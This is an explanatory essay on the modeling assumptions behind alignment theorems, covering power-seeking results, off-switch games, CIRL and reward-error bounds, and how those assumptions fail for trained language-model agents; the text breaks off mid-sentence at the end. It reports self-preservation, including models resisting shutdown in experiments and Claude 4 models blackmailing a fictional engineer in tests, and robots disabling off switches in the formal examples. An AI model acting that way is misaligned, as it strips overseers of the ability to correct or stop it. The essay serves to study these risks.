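# Modeling Assumptions That Separate Alignment Theorems from Real Trained Systems

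## What an alignment theorem assumes and what a trained system is

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what their designers want. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) defines the alignment problem as the gap between the true objective and the proxy that a system learns from. Developers train a system on something measurable that stands in for what they want, and this proxy shapes the system's behavior. Much of the work on this problem is experimental, but some of it consists of theorems, for instance about when an agent would resist shutdown or how much an observer could learn about a person's values from the person's behavior.

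Alignment theorems describe mathematical models that are simpler than any trained system. An idealization is an assumption that researchers know is false of real systems but make anyway so they can prove something. Idealizing is legitimate, and the economist Robert Solow began *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* (1956) by remarking that all theory rests on assumptions that are "not quite true". The hard part is working out which conclusions still hold when the assumptions are only roughly true.

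### A robot with an off switch

A hypothetical cleaning robot has an off button on its back. At each step the robot can clean, which earns one point, or bolt a plate over the button, which earns nothing. While the button is exposed, each step of cleaning carries a 10 percent chance that someone presses it. The robot then stays off for good and earns no more points. Once the plate is on, nobody can switch the robot off.

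This is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of an environment with states (exposed, covered, off), actions (clean, cover) and rewards, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is the robot's rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed. We compare policies by the expected total of the points the robot earns under each, counting later points for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a point one step from now is worth 0.9 and a point two steps from now is worth 0.81.

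A robot with its plate on earns a discounted total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Covering the button first takes a step that earns no reward, so that policy is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. The value V of only cleaning satisfies V = 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × V (one point now, then a 90 percent chance of carrying on, discounted), so V is about 5.3. Covering the button is therefore the optimal policy, the one with the highest expected reward. The regret of only cleaning, meaning how much less it is worth than the best policy in the comparison, is about 3.7. With a discount factor of 0.5, cleaning is better, since it is worth about 1.8 and covering is worth 1.

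Now suppose the robot does not know how often people press the button. Its hypothesis class, the set of possibilities it considers, has two members: 10 percent per step and 50 percent per step. Its prior is the probability it gives each before seeing any evidence, say one half. Five steps of cleaning then pass without a press. The chance of that was 59 percent under the first hypothesis and 3 percent under the second, so the robot's posterior, its probability after the evidence, is about 95 percent for the first. If people in fact press the button only on Fridays, neither hypothesis is right, and more data will only favour whichever is less wrong. Realizability is the assumption that the hypothesis class contains the truth.

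By a standard theorem, every MDP with finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below one has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. The definition of an MDP includes a further assumption, which is easy to miss because it is not listed among the theorem's conditions. It is that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. This assumption fails if people become more likely to press the button the longer the robot has been running, and the states do not record the running time. The model is then not an MDP, and the proof does not cover it.

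When a theorem's assumption fails, the proof no longer applies, and the conclusion may be true or false. For example, an optimal robot with a discount factor of 0.9 provably covers its button. A badly trained robot is not optimal, so the theorem does not apply to it, but it might still cover the button, perhaps because its training rewarded bolting plates onto things. It is therefore a mistake to cite the theorem as proof that real robots will cover their buttons, or to conclude that they won't because they are not optimal. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves results about optimal policies and leaves the extension to learned policies to future work.

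### Every, most and some

Suppose a very patient robot must end up permanently in one of three states: switched off, in the kitchen or in the hall. Only two of the six possible rankings of these states by reward put "off" first, so for most reward functions the optimal policy keeps the robot on. When Turner and colleagues say that optimal policies "tend to" take an action, they mean that the action is optimal for most reward functions.

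A claim about most reward functions is less informative when the robot's reward function is known. If the robot is rewarded only for being off, switching off is optimal, however many other reward functions favor staying on. Developers also don't choose reward functions at random, so the claim bears on a trained system only to the extent that training produces goals in roughly the proportions the claim assumes. A claim about every reward function doesn't depend on how training selects goals. A claim that some learner fails in at least one environment can refute a guarantee that it succeeds in all of them, but it doesn't tell a developer how common such environments are.

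Many "there exists" claims belong to impossibility results, theorems that no method can do some job. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the theory of language models, lists the search for hard limits on safety and alignment as a primary line of theoretical work. These limits rest on idealizations, as positive guarantees do, and their pessimism does not make them more reliable. The idealizations work differently, though. Scarce data weaken a guarantee that assumes unlimited data, but not an impossibility result that grants the observer unlimited data, since an observer with less data can do no better.

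An impossibility result is weaker when it relies on an excessive demand. Suppose an observer watches a robot forever and sees it cover its off button. The robot may "want" to keep running, or it may "want" to be off and be very bad at choosing. The observer can't tell which from any amount of footage without assuming something about how well the robot chooses. People who study behaviour usually do make such an assumption, and the impossibility proof depends on forbidding it.

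### Small errors that cost little and small errors that cost everything

Solow called an assumption "crucial" when a model's conclusions depend on it sensitively. He was criticizing the Harrod-Domar model of economic growth, in which a slight shift away from balance in the savings ratio or the growth of the labour force brings lasting unemployment or inflation. Solow kept every assumption except that production uses labour and capital in fixed proportions, and this instability seemed to disappear.

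The robot shows both kinds of dependence. If its reward function is wrong by at most ε in every state, the value of any policy shifts by at most ε + 0.9ε + 0.81ε + …, which is 10ε. The robot might overrate one policy by that much and underrate a better one by the same amount, so it loses at most 20ε. With an error of 0.01, it loses at most 0.2 points out of 9. This is gradual dependence. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that for language models, too, the loss from training on a proxy reward grows with the size of the error in that reward.

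The result depends abruptly on the assumption that the true hypothesis has a positive prior. If the 10 percent hypothesis has a prior of one in a million, 24 quiet steps in a row are enough to make it the most probable hypothesis. A prior of exactly zero, only a millionth lower, stays at zero whatever is observed, because updating multiplies the prior by a number.

Whether an error counts as small depends on how one measures it. The 20ε bound requires the reward to be nearly right in every state, including states the robot has never visited. If a reward function is exact in 999 states out of 1,000 but mistakenly gives 100 points a step for staying in a broom cupboard, an optimal robot will go to the cupboard. It also depends on what one measures. Raising the discount factor from 0.75 to 0.77 hardly changes the robot's score, but the best policy changes from leaving the button alone to covering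 it, so people no longer have a working off switch.

The bound ε also needs a justification. *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment*, a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, warns against assuming a bound merely because it permits a proof. The alternatives it gives are to solve the problem without the bound, find a bound that really holds, or enforce one. Cryptographers rely on a bound when they assume that an attacker's computing time grows only polynomially. Nobody has a comparable bound on a learned reward's error in situations its developers never tested.

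### How developers make a language-model agent

These theorems would now mostly have to describe language models that act through tools. Commercial developers publish only outlines of their training, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) releases every stage of its models' training, along with the data. The network has 7 or 32 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) over up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text. It then trains on another 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, and then on long documents. Several assumptions already fail at this point. Some proofs need an infinitely wide network, but this one is finite. Its hypothesis class is whatever a network of that size can compute, and no one has shown that this includes a true description of the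 world. Many proofs also require i.i.d. data, meaning independent draws from one fixed distribution, but the developers deliberately change the data mixture from stage to stage.

A pretrained model only continues text. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes the usual next steps. Developers first train the model on examples of instructions paired with good responses. They then collect comparisons between responses, train a separate reward model to predict which response people prefer, and use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring responses more likely. Some methods skip the reward model and learn from the comparisons directly. Either way, the training signal is an estimate of what people want, based on a finite number of judgments, and not all of those judgments are human. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 reports that crowd workers select preferred responses,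 and the company's *Claude's new constitution* explains that Claude also generates rankings of possible responses. The assumptions behind theorems about a known reward, or about values inferred from unlimited human behaviour, are hardest to satisfy in this kind of training.

Reinforcement learning on tasks comes next. The reward now comes from a check that a computer can run, such as whether an answer is correct or code passes its tests. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this the dominant way to build reasoning models and agents. The checks can be faulty, and Anthropic concedes in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) that a training environment may be "bugged, broken, or otherwise susceptible to unintended strategies".

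Training also stops short of an optimal policy. When Ettinger and colleagues ran their reinforcement learning for longer, the model kept improving, so the earlier version had not reached its best. Monteiro Paes and colleagues calculated the most reward that any method could gain for a given departure from the original model, and found that two standard algorithms fell well short of it on safety and summarization tasks. Proofs about debate between AI systems assume that both sides play perfectly, but developers would have to use algorithms like these to find that play. Training also involves more than one algorithm. For the largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), developers trained separate experts for search, tool use and other domains, merged their weights into one network, and fine-tuned the result. A convergence proof for a single algorithm does not cover a model assembled that way.

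In use, the model runs in a loop in which it reads some text, issues an action such as a search or a command, and reads the result. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) defines the policy as a map from the history of observations, actions and rewards to probabilities over the next action, because the agent never sees the underlying state. The agent may not see the whole history either. *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (2026) notes that such agents work from a bounded window of it. Tasks have also grown longer, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* announcement describes a model that works for days and coordinates hundreds of subagents. Many proofs let the agent return to any state and try again, but a model cannot unsend an email it sent on the first day. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which improves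 their answers. A logically omniscient agent, one that already knows every consequence of its beliefs, would gain nothing from this.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all the safety training for Anthropic's Claude 4 models consisted of chat without tools. This was enough while people mostly chatted with the models, but when tests gave the models tools, which differed from the conditions they were trained in, they sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid shutdown. Training on three million tokens of chat in which the model advises a user facing an ethical dilemma improved behaviour in those tests as much as training on 85 million tokens of scenarios that resembled them. Many proofs about reinforcement learning don't account for this transfer, because they assume a table with a separate entry for each state and action, where training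 on one entry leaves the others unchanged.

The table below sets one theorem and one conflicting fact beside each assumption.

| Assumption | A theorem that uses it | Conflicting fact about trained systems |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acts optimally | Optimal policies tend to seek power | Longer training still improves the policy |
| The reward is known or nearly right | Bound on the value lost to a small reward error | Reward models are estimates, and automatic checks have bugs |
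| An observer sees unlimited human behaviour | Behaviour alone cannot reveal values | Developers have finitely many comparisons, some made by models |
| Debaters play at equilibrium | Perfect debate lets a weak judge settle very hard questions | Standard algorithms stop short of the best achievable reward |
| The hypothesis class contains the truth | Solomonoff's convergence theorem for prediction | A network of fixed size must model a far larger world |
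| Computation is unlimited | Optimality results for AIXI, an uncomputable ideal agent | Models answer better when they reason for longer |
| Data are i.i.d. | Generalization bounds from statistical learning theory | Safety training was mostly chat, while use involved tools |
| Values sit in a table and one algorithm updates them | Safe interruptibility of Q-learning | Training on chat changes behaviour with tools |
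| The network is infinitely wide | Neural tangent kernel theorem | Networks have finite width and billions of parameters |
| The environment is fully observed, memoryless and reset | Regret bounds for MDPs in which every state stays reachable | Agents see part of a history and take irreversible actions |

The rows are not independent. *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment* describes a "vicious synergy" in which the failure of one assumption undermines another. In the Claude 4 work, for example, Kutasov and colleagues tried to select good training examples with the preference model that supplied rewards for their chat training. This worked less well than using a language model to judge the examples, and they concluded that the preference model was poorly calibrated about proper conduct in that setting. A reward that may have been nearly right for chat became unreliable because the situations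 had changed.

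## Optimal agents and the power-seeking theorems

Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would all pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on and gathering resources, because these help with almost any final goal. Steve Omohundro (2008) and Nick Bostrom (2012) argued for it informally. Turner and colleagues set out to prove a version of it for optimal agents, and later theorems relax some of their assumptions.

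### A fork with four endings

Suppose the cleaning robot must choose between two actions. One switches it off permanently. The other takes it into a corridor that leads to the kitchen, the hall and the study, and once the robot enters a room it stays there. Each of these four end states gives a fixed reward at every step, and the four rewards are drawn independently from the same distribution, say uniform between 0 and 1. A robot that maximizes long-run average reward goes to the end state with the highest reward. Each end state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the robot switches itself off for a quarter of reward functions. A robot that chose between the two actions at random, with equal probability, would switch itself off half the time.

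The one-quarter chance of shutdown depends on the robot being patient as well as optimal. A robot that cares only about the next step compares the reward for being off with the reward for standing in the corridor. If those two rewards are also independent draws from one distribution, the chance of shutdown goes back up to a half.

Turner and colleagues define the POWER of a state as how well an agent can do from there, averaged over many possible goals:

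POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here γ is the discount factor, V* is the highest discounted total reward the agent can collect from state s, R(s) is the reward for being in s, and E is the average over a distribution of reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out a reward the agent can no longer influence, and the factor in front converts the total into a reward per step. The off state has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw between 0 and 1. The corridor has a POWER of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws. An action seeks power relative to another if it leads to a state with more POWER. By this definition, the robot seeks power when it walks into the corridor.

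The main theorems avoid the strong assumption that rewards are independent draws from one distribution by comparing each reward function with its permutations, which assign the same rewards to different states. If the four end states have rewards 9, 5, 2 and 0, there are 24 ways to assign those numbers. Six of them assign the 9 to being off, and 18 assign it to a room. "Most reward functions" means that, whatever reward function one starts from, at least as many of its permutations favour one action as favour the other. Each permutation counts equally, however likely it is that anyone would build an agent with that reward. The count becomes a statement about probability only when permuting the rewards leaves their distribution unchanged, as it does when they are independent draws from one distribution.

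A symmetry condition determines which of two actions most reward functions favor. Swapping the names of some pairs of states must turn the set of futures available after the other action into part of the set available after the favored one. For a robot that maximizes average reward, only the end states matter, so swapping "off" with "kitchen" is enough. For other discount factors, the match has to hold along the whole path, and Turner and colleagues concede that environments rarely satisfy this. Irregular randomness in the environment can also break the symmetry.

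The shutdown result applies to the average-reward case. If an agent can reach at least three states where it could stay forever, then for any one of those states, most reward functions make it optimal to end up somewhere else. An agent can never leave a shutdown state, so to end up elsewhere it must avoid shutdown altogether. In Pac-Man, for instance, most reward functions favour escaping the ghosts, though few of them resemble the game's score.

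The action most likely to be optimal can lead to a state with less POWER. In one of the paper's examples, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3. The second action is optimal with probability 2/3, because the state with more POWER is a detour for most goals. An optimal agent therefore won't necessarily tend to choose the state that gives it more options.

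### Replacing optimality with retargetability

This argument depends less on optimality than it seems to. A robot that always heads for the worst-paying end state also switches itself off for only a quarter of reward functions. Turner and Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), identify the property it shares with the optimal robot, which they call retargetability. A decision procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if a fixed swap of its inputs makes it pick the second set whenever it would have picked the first.

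If a reward function leads the robot to switch off at the fork, swapping the rewards for "off" and the kitchen sends it to the kitchen instead. Similar swaps send it to the hall or the study. The three swaps produce three different reward functions, and no other reward function that leads to shutdown produces any of the same three. So at least three times as many permutations lead to a room as lead to shutdown. Likewise, in the general theorem, n suitable swaps give a ratio of at least n to one. The theorem does not apply to a procedure that always picks "off", because such a procedure is not retargetable.

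The theorem also covers a robot that picks one of the four end states at random and goes there. This robot switches off a quarter of the time, while the robot that tosses a coin at the fork switches off half the time. Turner and Tadepalli compare the first to driving to a random destination and the second to turning the steering wheel at random.

Turner and Tadepalli apply the theorem to machine learning by treating the whole training process as a decision procedure that takes in a reward function and outputs a trained policy. Their main example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which a character collects items such as keys and swords from a series of rooms. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, explores too poorly to leave the first room whatever the items are worth, so changing the reward cannot retarget it to other rooms. A better algorithm might explore three more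 rooms and find a sword there. If it trains a policy to stay in the first room with the key, the key must be worth more than the sword, and swapping the two values produces a policy that leaves. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will in general be more retargetable, and so more prone to produce power-seeking agents.

This replaces the assumption of optimal action with a condition on training. For every reward function in the count, changing the reward has to change what the trained system does in the right direction. Turner and Tadepalli prove this for simple learners and argue for it less formally in the game. Nobody has shown it for language model training.

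The result also depends on whether the permutations rearrange rewards for actions or rewards for later outcomes. Suppose that only one of the five actions available at the start of the game keeps the character alive. For most reward functions, a procedure that responds to rewards for actions will pick one of the other four, and the character will die. A procedure that responds to rewards for later outcomes will usually keep the character alive, because far more outcomes are reachable if it survives. In both cases, every permutation counts equally, including those that produce rewards no developer would choose.

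### Goals that fit the training data

Developers test whether a trained system behaves well, which rules out some of the goals it could have learned. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) model this in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They assume that the agent learns a goal, represented as a reward function, and behaves optimally for that goal during training. The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function for which the agent's training behaviour is optimal. In the game CoinRun, where the coin always sits at the end of the level during training, the set includes both "reach the coin" and "reach the end". When researchers moved the coin, trained agents ran past it to the end.

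The theorem concerns a situation the agent has never met, from which it can't get back to any state it saw in training. One action shuts it down. Since no training state is reachable, training doesn't constrain the rewards there, and permuting them in any compatible goal gives another compatible goal. The retargetability argument then applies. If the agent can reach n states that it can keep revisiting, and it discounts the future little enough, avoiding shutdown is better under at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals. With three such states, the kitchen, the hall and the study, the fraction is at least three quarters.

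The true share can be much higher, depending on how often the agent collects the off state's reward. Turner and colleagues let the agent collect it at every step, but Krakovna and Kramar let the agent collect it only once. If it is collected once, the discount factor is 0.9, and the corridor has no reward, then shutdown is optimal only when the off state's reward is more than nine times the best room's. If the four rewards are independent uniform draws between 0 and 1, the chance of that is about 1 in 2,900. The robot and the fork are the same as before, so the difference comes from the modeler's choice of whether a machine that is off keeps collecting reward.

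Up to this point, the proof only counts goals. To conclude that a trained agent will probably avoid shutdown, Krakovna and Kramar assume that training picks a goal uniformly at random from the compatible set, and they list this among the simplifying assumptions they would like others to relax. If training instead produced the goal "do what the operators ask" 95 percent of the time, the agent would nearly always switch off when asked, even if three quarters of the compatible goals favoured avoiding shutdown. Counting goals doesn't settle whether some goals are more likely to result from training, because that depends on the network and the learning algorithm.

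### Reward as a training signal

In May 2023 Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, the blog post that accompanied the first paper, calling the post "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". Turner objected that the post treats reward as what a trained agent tries to get.

Turner had set out the argument a year earlier in *Reward is not the optimization target*. In REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, the network acts, a separate program computes a reward, and a parameter update scaled by that reward makes the actions just taken more likely. The network need not receive the reward as an input, represent it or aim at it. A robot rewarded for clean floors might learn to pursue clean floors, to keep its brushes moving, or to follow habits that no single goal describes well. Turner calls an agent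 a reward optimizer only if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward.

Turner later limited the claim to methods like REINFORCE and PPO, which adjust a policy directly without learning a model of the environment. An agent that predicts the reward of each plan and carries out the one with the highest score does aim at predicted reward. The forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* cites the writer gwern's view that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms, and asks for proofs or experiments that would show which algorithms this is true of.

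If Turner is right about policy-gradient training, the first theorem describes which behavior is optimal under a reward function but does not establish what a network trained on that function will do. The objection applies less to retargetability, which treats reward as an input to training and concerns only how the output changes. Krakovna and Kramar also let the learned goal differ from the training reward, though they still assume the agent has learned a goal.

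### From keeping options open to taking over

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that even if the theorems described trained systems, it would not follow that such systems would take power from humanity. Money would help with most people's goals, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about fairness and other people's welfare. The theorems concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents would also gather resources at others' expense.

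Thorstad also asks what happens if developers replace the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does something harmless, like counting sheep. If the robot can settle in any of ten such states or its three rooms, ten thirteenths of reward functions favour Dreamland. If counting states predicts behaviour, developers have an easy fix for shutdown avoidance. If it doesn't, because a capable agent would treat the dream states as much the same, then it was not a good guide to shutdown avoidance either.

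The *Montezuma's Revenge* example suggests a way to block this trick. The reward there depends only on which items the character holds, and the permutations swap the values of items, so adding a thousand empty rooms would not change the count. But applying this approach to a trained system requires knowing which features of the world its goal depends on, and the theorems take that as given.

Thorstad's most general objection is that we learn little about an agent by permuting its goals. Someone who helps an old lady across the street could have had the opposite values and robbed her, but their upbringing made that unlikely, and listing more crimes they could have committed doesn't make it more likely. Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this objection, accepting that designers try to specify good rewards but replying that rewards which avoid bad power-seeking may be hard to specify.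 They may be right, but their theorem doesn't show that such rewards are hard to specify.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) offers the best partial defence. It replaces the Markov decision process with a finite tree of choices and chance events, and allows the agent any preferences over the final outcomes. It defines power as the range of probability distributions over outcomes that the agent can bring about. If one branch offers everything another does and more, an agent with randomly drawn goals is more likely to take it than the other. If it offers more in every direction, the agent takes it with probability one. Both results hold for any distribution over goals that treats outcomes alike, rules no goals out and gives zero probability to having no preferences at all.

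Tarsney then proves that no such notion of power can rank every pair of options. For example, an agent might choose between two options, each with four possible outcomes. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the others with a probability of 1/3 each. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others with 1/6 each. An agent that values three outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0 prefers the first option, which has an expected utility of 1 against 5/6. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the other three at 0 prefers the second, by 1/2 to 1/3. Which option a random agent favours depends on how common each kind of agent is, and we can't determine that if we know nothing about agents' goals.

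The gap closes when an agent could gain absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome at will. Every expected-utility maximizer values absolute power at least as highly as anything else it could have, and near-absolute power nearly as highly. So the argument is more predictive for an agent that could plausibly overpower everyone than for one surrounded by strong rivals. Even absolute power for one agent need not reduce another's. In Tarsney's example, friends ordering pizza are all so deferential that any one of them could dictate the toppings, so each has absolute power over the order. Gallow is more sceptical in *Instrumental Divergence*, finding that random desires bias rational agents towards preserving their desires and leaving less to chance, but not towards power as such.

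Tarsney points out that even a 50 percent chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be alarming, but doesn't claim that the goals of real systems resemble random draws. On this reading, the theorems describe a default tendency, and the important question is how reliably training removes it.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that Krakovna and Kramar's uniform draw badly misrepresents how training affects behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Someone who has learned not to steal garden snakes will not steal an albino snake, even if they have never seen one. If every goal compatible with training were equally likely, the earlier lesson would have no effect on how they treat the albino snake. Language models do carry lessons over to new situations, though imperfectly. In the Claude 4 work described earlier, training on ethical advice in chat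 improved the models' conduct with tools, which could not have happened if training left behaviour in unfamiliar situations unconstrained.

### Shutdown experiments with language models

Thorstad also reviews the largest experiment on shutdown so far. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave 13 language models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. Three of the most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 percent of runs. When the prompt told them to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 percent when the prompt said that shutdown took priority over everything else.

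Thorstad stresses that most of the resistance came from one model, which is fair for the runs with explicit instructions, but in the original condition three of the 13 models resisted nearly every time.

Schlatter and colleagues measured how often particular models resisted shutdown under particular prompts, whereas the theorems count reward functions, so these percentages do not estimate the fractions in the theorems. The models were also instructed to solve problems, which gave them a simple reason to keep going when shutdown would stop them. A closer test would give one model many different goals, by permuting the values assigned to a set of outcomes that includes being off, and count how often it stayed on.

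The large effect of a sentence in the prompt does suggest that these models are retargetable, with the prompt as the input. It also suggests that the number of options left open did not drive the behaviour, since the instruction to comply did not change those options. In a follow-up that supports this, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda at Google DeepMind found that resistance disappeared in three leading models when they explained in the prompt how to comply with the shutdown. It also disappeared when they told the models in the prompt that the operators would wipe them and replace them with a more capable system, which an agent trying to preserve itself should have resisted more strongly.

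A different theorem fits the original condition better. Elliott Thornley proved in 2024, under six assumptions about rational preference, that an agent will try to prevent its off button from being pressed whenever it prefers what it expects to happen if the button is left unpressed. The proof doesn't depend on counting goals. Thorstad answers that a request to shut down changes the situation, because it is evidence that carrying on would be harmful and because an agent may care about honouring requests. Thornley's assumptions rule out caring about requests in this way, since they make the agent indifferent to whether it has tampered with the button, as long as everything else turns out the same.

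Training can also change the tendency directly. Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents in small simulated grids, where the agents collect coins and can press a button that postpones shutdown. Ordinary reinforcement learning often produces agents that press the button, because a longer run earns more coins. A different reward produced agents that were close to indifferent between long and short runs and still collected nearly as many coins as possible in the time they had. Thorstad objects that an agent with this indifference will often stop early even when a longer run would let it do far more good.

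## A reward function that is known or nearly right

The robots in the power-seeking theorems know their reward functions exactly, so they learn nothing about what outcomes are worth when someone reaches for the off switch. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) does not make this assumption. Its robot tries to maximize a person's utility without knowing what that utility is, so it can treat the person's wish to switch it off as evidence about that utility.

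### Why an uncertain robot waits

Suppose the cleaning robot finds a pile of papers on the floor and considers throwing them out. It puts the probability that the papers are rubbish at 80 percent. Throwing them out is worth 1 to the owner if they are rubbish and −3 if they matter, so doing it at once has an expected value of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. Switching itself off is worth 0. The robot can also announce its plan and wait, so that the owner can switch it off. A rational owner will let it go ahead if the papers are rubbish and switch it off if they matter, so waiting has an expected value of 0.8.

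In general, let U be the value of the action to the person. Without consulting anyone, the robot can get the larger of E[U] and 0. By waiting it gets the average of whichever is larger in each case, which is never less. The advantage of waiting is

Δ = min{E[U | U > 0] Pr(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] Pr(U < 0)}

In the example, this is the smaller of 0.8 and 0.6. It is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The proof is a version of the theorem that free information never hurts a rational decision-maker.

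If the owner makes the wrong choice with probability p, waiting is worth 0.8 − 1.4p, which beats acting at once as long as p is below about 43 percent. A robot that is 99 percent sure the papers are rubbish stops waiting once p exceeds about 3 percent. If it is certain, any chance that the owner will make a mistake is reason enough to disable the switch.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also model a person who errs mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting becomes

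Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the person lets the robot proceed, π′ is how fast that probability rises with U, and C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The robot waits if it is uncertain enough and the person's choices track U closely enough. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool meets neither condition, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues agree that it shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. Making the robot as uncertain as possible doesn't solve the problem, because a robot with too little information about what people want is not much use to them. In the paper's simulations, this loss of usefulness grew with the number of actions the robot had to choose from.

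The person's decision is the robot's only source of information in this game. With another source, the robot might disable the switch, find out what the papers are worth, and decide for itself. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) lets the person communicate preferences beforehand, and finds that when the person is boundedly rational, the robot must be uncertain for it to keep its switch. *Human Control* (2023) studies cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the more general setting in which a robot pursues a human reward it can't observe. The paper's sufficient conditions for safe shutdown include the person never asking for shutdown needlessly and the robot knowing what the person has observed.

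### When the robot's model leaves out the truth

The argument also requires the robot's prior to give some probability to the papers mattering. If it gives none, Δ is zero with a perfectly rational owner. With an owner who errs with probability p, Δ is −p, so the robot throws the papers out without asking. When the owner rushes over to stop it, the robot can only conclude that the owner is making a mistake.

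Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how much harm such an error can do. The robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on what the person wants. In a tenth of cases, a sign error in the robot's code turns the −50 into 54. The faulty robot then takes the risky action whatever the person recommends. The person therefore loses 50 in 5 percent of all cases, which lowers the game's expected value by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the expected value is negative. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty robot expects to do better by ignoring it.

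Hard-coding obedience to the shutdown command raises the expected value to 0.9, but only if the robot can't avoid the place where the command works. If the faulty robot can avoid that place, it does. A large reward for shutting down makes the robot shut down even when nothing is wrong. If the reward equals what the robot would otherwise have received, the outcome depends on trivial factors, such as whether the robot can use the button's parts for something else.

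Testing the robot's model before trusting it may not help either. One proposal is to let the robot act alone only if it has predicted the person's choices accurately. Carey imagines a robot that represents a good action and a bad one as the same action. It predicts the person's choices perfectly, then takes the bad action every time. Carey prefers a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that overrides everything else. This design replaces an assumption about the whole prior with two narrower ones, that the module works and that the robot has no incentive to disable it. The narrower assumptions look easier to check in a language model, which has no written-out prior to inspect.

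### A small average error can hide a large one

A sign error is a gross mistake, but a reward model with a small average error can also lead a robot to choose the worst action. Suppose a robot has 1,000 possible actions and picks the one with the highest score. Of these, 999 are worth 1, and the reward model scores them correctly. The last is worth 0 but gets a score of 2. The average error is 2/1,000, or 0.002, but the robot picks the last action.

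A limit on every error is much more useful. If a robot's scores are all within e of the truth, it loses at most 2e, by the same reasoning that gave the cleaning robot's 20ε bound.

The average error can also limit the loss, if it is small enough for the number of actions. With 1,000 equally weighted actions, an average error of 0.0001 means the errors add up to 0.1, so the robot can't lose more than 0.1. With a million actions, the same average allows errors that add up to 100. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) proves that in Markov decision processes, a sufficiently low expected error guarantees low regret, but for any fixed level of error, some data distributions still allow high regret. A language model chooses among so many possible responses that the guarantee is hard to use.

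The harm an error in the reward function can do depends on how far optimization moves the system from the data used to measure that error. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) bounds regret partly by the root-mean-square error on the original policy's responses multiplied by √(1 + χ²), where χ² measures how far the new policy has moved from the original. If the original policy picks among the 1,000 actions at random, the root-mean-square error is about 0.063. For a new policy that always picks the bad action, the multiplier is about 31.6 and the product is 2, which equals the error in that action's score. A quantilizer (Taylor, 2016) picks at random from a top fraction of actions instead of taking the best. If it uses the top tenth, the multiplier is only about 3.2, and it picks the bad action once in a hundred times, losing 0.01 on average.

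Even a limit on every error has to be small compared with the differences between policies, which can be much smaller than the largest reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example with three states. An agent waits in a common state with reward 0, passes through an instrumental state with reward −1, reaches a goal with a large reward, and returns to the common state. If the goal is worth 20 and the agent has a 1 percent chance of leaving the common state at each step, the best policy averages about 0.19 per step. If the reward model gives the instrumental state 1 instead of −1, the optimal policy under that model is to stay there forever, for a true average of −1, the worst possible. The error of 2 is only a tenth of the goal's reward, but it is about ten times the best policy's average reward. Marklund and colleagues argue that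 reward learning tends to make this kind of error because people's choices reflect what they expect a state to lead to as well as what it is worth in itself.

### A penalty for moving away from the base model

Developers usually limit how far a language model moves by subtracting a penalty from the reward. The standard penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained policy P and the base model Q:

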